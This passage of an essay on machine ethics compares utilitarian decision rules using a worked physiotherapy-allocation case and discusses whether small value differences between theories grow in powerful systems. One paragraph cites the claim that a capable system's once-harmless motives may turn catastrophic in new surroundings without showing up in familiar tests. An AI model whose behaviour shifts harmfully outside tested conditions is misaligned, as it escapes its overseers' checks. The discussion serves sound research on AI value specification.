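The expected-total verdict is no firmer. C beats A only if its chance of success is above 43.75%, so a modest correction to the forecast would change the result. Very mild caution would also change it, since r(p) = p^1.2 gives an even chance a weight of about 0.435, just under that threshold. The risk-weighted verdict, by contrast, doesn't depend on Ben and Cal succeeding or failing together. If their results were independent, C's risk-weighted total would rise from 108 to 116, and A would still win.

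Maximin over persons gives the most stable verdict in the table, but it does so by ignoring most of the information. B wins however small Ann's gain is and however much Ben and Cal could have gained.

The degree of priority may also depend on how well off people are in general. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) describes welfare functions that use a set of possible weights on people's welfare. In one version, the set grows as welfare rises, so the function is close to utilitarian when everyone is badly off and gives more priority to the worst-off person when people are well off. The paper compares this change to the crisis standards that intensive care units use when capacity runs short. It also describes the opposite version, in which priority to the worst off increases as welfare falls.

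If Ann's case has only options A and B, and Ann gets a weight of x while Ben and Cal share the rest equally, B wins once x is above about 0.42. Counting everyone equally makes x = 1/3, so A wins. Halving every number changes neither that threshold nor the verdict under any fixed power k. But if x depends on how well off everyone is, it could be 0.35 in an epidemic and 0.5 in an ordinary month. The program would then help Ben and Cal in the epidemic and Ann in the ordinary month, although the options offer everybody the same proportional gains in both.

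A hospital may want such a function, but a customer who tests the program only in ordinary months would misjudge what it will do in an epidemic.

### Where all the variants agree

Doing nothing fails under every rule in the table. For all the rules based directly on welfare, this is because B dominates it, meaning that B is at least as good for every person in every possible outcome and better for at least one person in at least one outcome. B raises Ann from 4 to 25 and leaves Ben and Cal as they were.

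The total and prioritarian sums go up whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, so both rank B above doing nothing. This holds for any positive exponent and wherever the designer sets the zero, as long as no level falls below it. Caution doesn't change the ranking, because the results of both options are certain.

Maximin over persons gives a weaker guarantee. If nobody loses, the lowest level can't fall, but it may not rise. A also dominates doing nothing, yet both score 4 under maximin because Ann is no better off. B scores higher only because the person it helps is the worst off. If A were the only alternative to leaving the physiotherapist idle, a maximin module would permit either, unless it broke the tie with leximin.

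C doesn't dominate doing nothing, because a failed course leaves Ben and Cal worse off than before. A module that applied maximin over outcomes to the total would rank doing nothing above C, since the lowest possible total is 102 for doing nothing and 76 for C. It would rank A above both.

For the other rules, the agreement depends on the numbers. A threshold of 100 instead of 120 would permit doing nothing, even though Ann could have 21 more without anybody else getting less. In the preference row, doing nothing scores 0 because Ann, Ben and Cal all want sessions. If all three wanted to be left alone, a preference module would select doing nothing, no matter how much more pleasant treatment would make their lives. A code of doing nothing would rank first if each of the other three codes destroyed enough trust.

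A designer who has chosen a welfare-based rule that always rewards such gains, but hasn't yet chosen an exponent, can already have the program delete dominated options. Dominated options also make good tests, since a program that ranks doing nothing above B either is faulty or does so for a reason its designer should be able to explain. But such tests can't identify which variant a program uses. None of A, B and C dominates another, so deleting dominated options leaves the whole dispute about Ann unresolved.

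### Do small differences grow?

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) argue in *Which consequentialism?* that disagreements like these are a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a consequentialist machine. They say consequentialism has many "free variables", settings on which people's intuitions conflict. *Moral divergence*, a LessWrong wiki summary of the paper, lists examples such as how much each pleasant or painful state is worth, how to define a preference, and how to combine people's utilities.

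According to LessWrong, Shulman and colleagues argue that machines built on different utilitarian theories may behave differently, even if the theories seem to recommend roughly the same actions. They draw on psychological research, much of which suggests that people judge by unconscious intuition and find their reasons afterwards. Two human utilitarians may therefore agree because they share intuitions, not because their theories imply the same thing. A machine with only the explicit theory would lack any intuition its designers had failed to write down.

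A doctor who believes in maximising expected welfare might still hesitate over option C, because it risks injuring two patients who are doing fairly well, and find some reason not to choose it. The program books the course because its expected welfare is higher, at 140 against 132.

*Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), a companion paper by the same authors, considers more powerful machines. It borrows Gary Drescher's distinction between machines that follow rules of the form "in this situation, do that" and machines that choose whatever maximises a utility function over outcomes. The first kind copes badly with new situations, so the authors expect very capable systems to need an architecture closer to the second. But as such a system's knowledge, abilities and surroundings change, motives that used to produce harmless behaviour may produce catastrophic behaviour, and testing the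 system in familiar surroundings wouldn't reveal this.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains more directly why more power could make two theories disagree more. Hedonists and preference utilitarians both want people to be healthy now, because health helps with nearly everything either group values. Once everyone is healthy and people can use technology to produce very specific kinds of well-being, the two groups no longer have this shared goal to work towards. A life optimised for pleasure might be uniform bliss, in which the person has hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and a preference utilitarian might consider that worse than an ordinary life.

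Ann's case shows that greater power alone isn't enough. If we leave out C again and multiply the gains by ten, A would give 4, 199 and 199, and B would give 214, 49 and 49. A still has the higher total, but it now has the higher sum of square roots too (30.2 against 28.6), so the two rules no longer disagree. This is because the benefit to Ben and Cal has grown, while most of Ann's larger gain would come after she had stopped being badly off.

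The disagreement returns if the machine can also divide its effort into arbitrarily small amounts. One unit of effort adds either 21 to Ann's welfare or 15 each to Ben's and Cal's.

| Units of effort | Highest total (Ann, Ben, Cal) | Highest sum of square roots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4, 64, 64 | 24, 50, 50 |
| 10 | 4, 199, 199 | 73, 150, 150 |
| 100 | 4, 1,549, 1,549 | 563, 1,150, 1,150 |

A machine that maximises the total never directs any effort to Ann, since the same effort always adds 30 elsewhere. Her loss, compared with what she would get from the prioritarian machine, grows from 20 to 559. A wide choice of options seems to matter at least as much to the divergence argument as power does, because a choice between only two options can't reflect a small difference in values very precisely.

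In a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander approaches the same problem through statistics. Different measures of happiness usually give similar rankings, but they differ at the top. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, while Latin American countries come first when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Both measures put Costa Rica above North Korea, so two people who had each learned a different measure might never notice the difference.

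Imperfect correlation by itself is a mild problem, though. Suppose two measures of welfare are normally distributed across the available options, with a correlation of 0.9. If a machine picks the best of ten options by the first measure, its choice will on average score about 0.15 standard deviations below the best option on the second. With a million options, the shortfall grows to about 0.49. But in both cases the machine gets, on average, 90% of the improvement over an average option that it would have got by using the second measure directly.

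The result is terrible only if the correlation breaks down outside the familiar range. Alexander thinks it does, at least between whole moral systems. He expects a universe optimised for one system to be abominable by the standards of another, so he doubts that correlated measures are the right comparison. Forethought's example of bliss without preferences suggests how the correlation could break down. The example is speculative, but it is more convincing than extending a trend.

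### The case for everyday agreement

Stenseke argues the opposite in a 2025 doctoral thesis at Lund University. Philosophers design thought experiments such as the trolley problem to find exactly where two theories disagree, and so ignore the overwhelming number of cases where they agree. He suggests competing theories can instead serve as complementary strategies for different situations.

*Bounded Morality* (2026) makes a similar argument. Moral reasoning takes time and effort, so agents with limited resources have to economise. A utilitarian considers many people, while a contractualist, who asks which principles people could justify to one another, considers fewer things in more depth. Two agents that disagree may therefore be approximating the same objective in different ways. The paper adds that many failures of AI systems may come from reasoning that doesn't suit the situation rather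 than from a wrong objective.

That probably explains some real disagreements. Two programs that both maximise the total could choose differently if one stopped calculating before it included the risk of injury in C. But it can't explain the disagreement about Ann, because every welfare level and probability in the case is known and the sums take a few seconds. The expected-total and prioritarian modules would still disagree with unlimited time.

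People also agree less often about allocation than about everyday moral questions. They agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and that curing a disease is good, but a program that divides a physiotherapist's fixed month of time has to help one patient at another's expense. Using the physiotherapist at all is uncontroversial, and the program would choose to do so under any of the variants.

The argument about missing intuitions is partly out of date. In 2009 a designer would have had to write an intuition down or find a way to teach it, but language models now pick up many intuitions from human text. In Himmelreich's tests, GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing the man off the footbridge, and we need not suppose that a programmer had entered a rule about footbridges to explain this. The argument still applies in full to explicit modules like those in the table, which contain only what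 somebody has entered.

Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics needs the help of moral psychology to succeed fully. According to LessWrong, they reject explicit, top-down theories but are also cautious about bottom-up learning, since a machine may generalise wrongly from its examples. In training experiments by Tennant and colleagues, a model learned to cooperate even in a game where cooperating lowered the joint payoff, which suggests that the caution about bottom-up learning was justified. An explicit module is still reasonable for a narrow program like the hospital's if the designer says exactly what is in it.

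### What it takes to reproduce a verdict

Nobody could predict what will happen to Ann just because a program's documentation calls it "utilitarian". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even classic utilitarianism combines many distinct claims, and a program needs further details that no philosopher had a reason to specify.

Stenseke divides the route from a theory to a working machine into four steps: interpreting the theory, choosing how it should guide decisions, turning that into an algorithm, and adapting the algorithm to the place where the machine will work. Each step leaves choices that can change the machine's behaviour. Even if a community agreed on the first two steps, the programmers could still build a machine that fails to reflect the community's morality. Ethicists may not be able to check the later steps, or engineers the earlier ones.

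Ann's case shows how to work out what the documentation has to include. To reproduce the verdict, a reader needs to know every detail that can affect it.

| Detail to document | How it can matter in Ann's case |
| --- | --- |
| Who counts, and how well off they are beforehand | If the program leaves Ann out, B is no better than doing nothing. |
| The available options and the probability of each outcome | Lowering C's chance of success to 43% changes the expected-total verdict from C to A. |
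| What the numbers measure | Pleasure favours C, but the patients' own preferences favour A. |
| The period they cover | If Ben's and Cal's gains last two-thirds as long as Ann's, B beats A on total welfare (a gain of 21 against 20). |
| The zero, the unit and the comparison between people | Adding 20 to every level changes the square-root verdict from B to C. Tripling Ann's preference scores changes the preference verdict from A to B. |
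| The formula for combining people | Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the ex post verdict from B to C. |
| The formula for combining outcomes, and which sum comes first | With an exponent of 0.65, ex ante priority chooses C and ex post priority chooses B. |
| Whether the module judges acts or codes, and its forecast for each code | If no code costs any trust, the best code leads to C instead of B. |
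| The test for permissibility, and how the program breaks ties | A threshold of 120 permits all three options. |
| Rounding, time limits and fallback rules | With an exponent of 0.7, rounding to whole numbers turns C's narrow win into a tie with B. |

Published systems usually cover only part of this list. Their arithmetic is explicit, but Jeremy has no input for duration, HERA leaves the meaning of its utilities to the modeller, and Berreby and colleagues' rule-utilitarian clause depends on how someone classifies the actions. Tolmeijer and colleagues list the definition of utility among the main difficulties for consequentialist systems, so designers understandably leave it open. But a hospital that buys the program has to settle the definition, because it must give the program a number for Ann.

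Complete documentation wouldn't show that the verdict is right, or even that one module is better than another. Stenseke hoped to develop a moral benchmark for comparing such machines, but came to think that morality doesn't lend itself to measurement as image recognition does. Two machines that differ in theory, algorithm and environment have no obvious common scale.

The documentation should also include at least one worked case with every intermediate score, because a correct verdict can come from a wrong calculation. With square roots, ex ante and ex post priority both give B as the verdict for Ann, so someone who reimplements an ex post module and checks only the verdict will think it works. But if the new program gives C a score of 18.5 instead of 18, it is computing ex ante priority, and its verdict will sometimes differ from the ex post one when the exponent or the options change.
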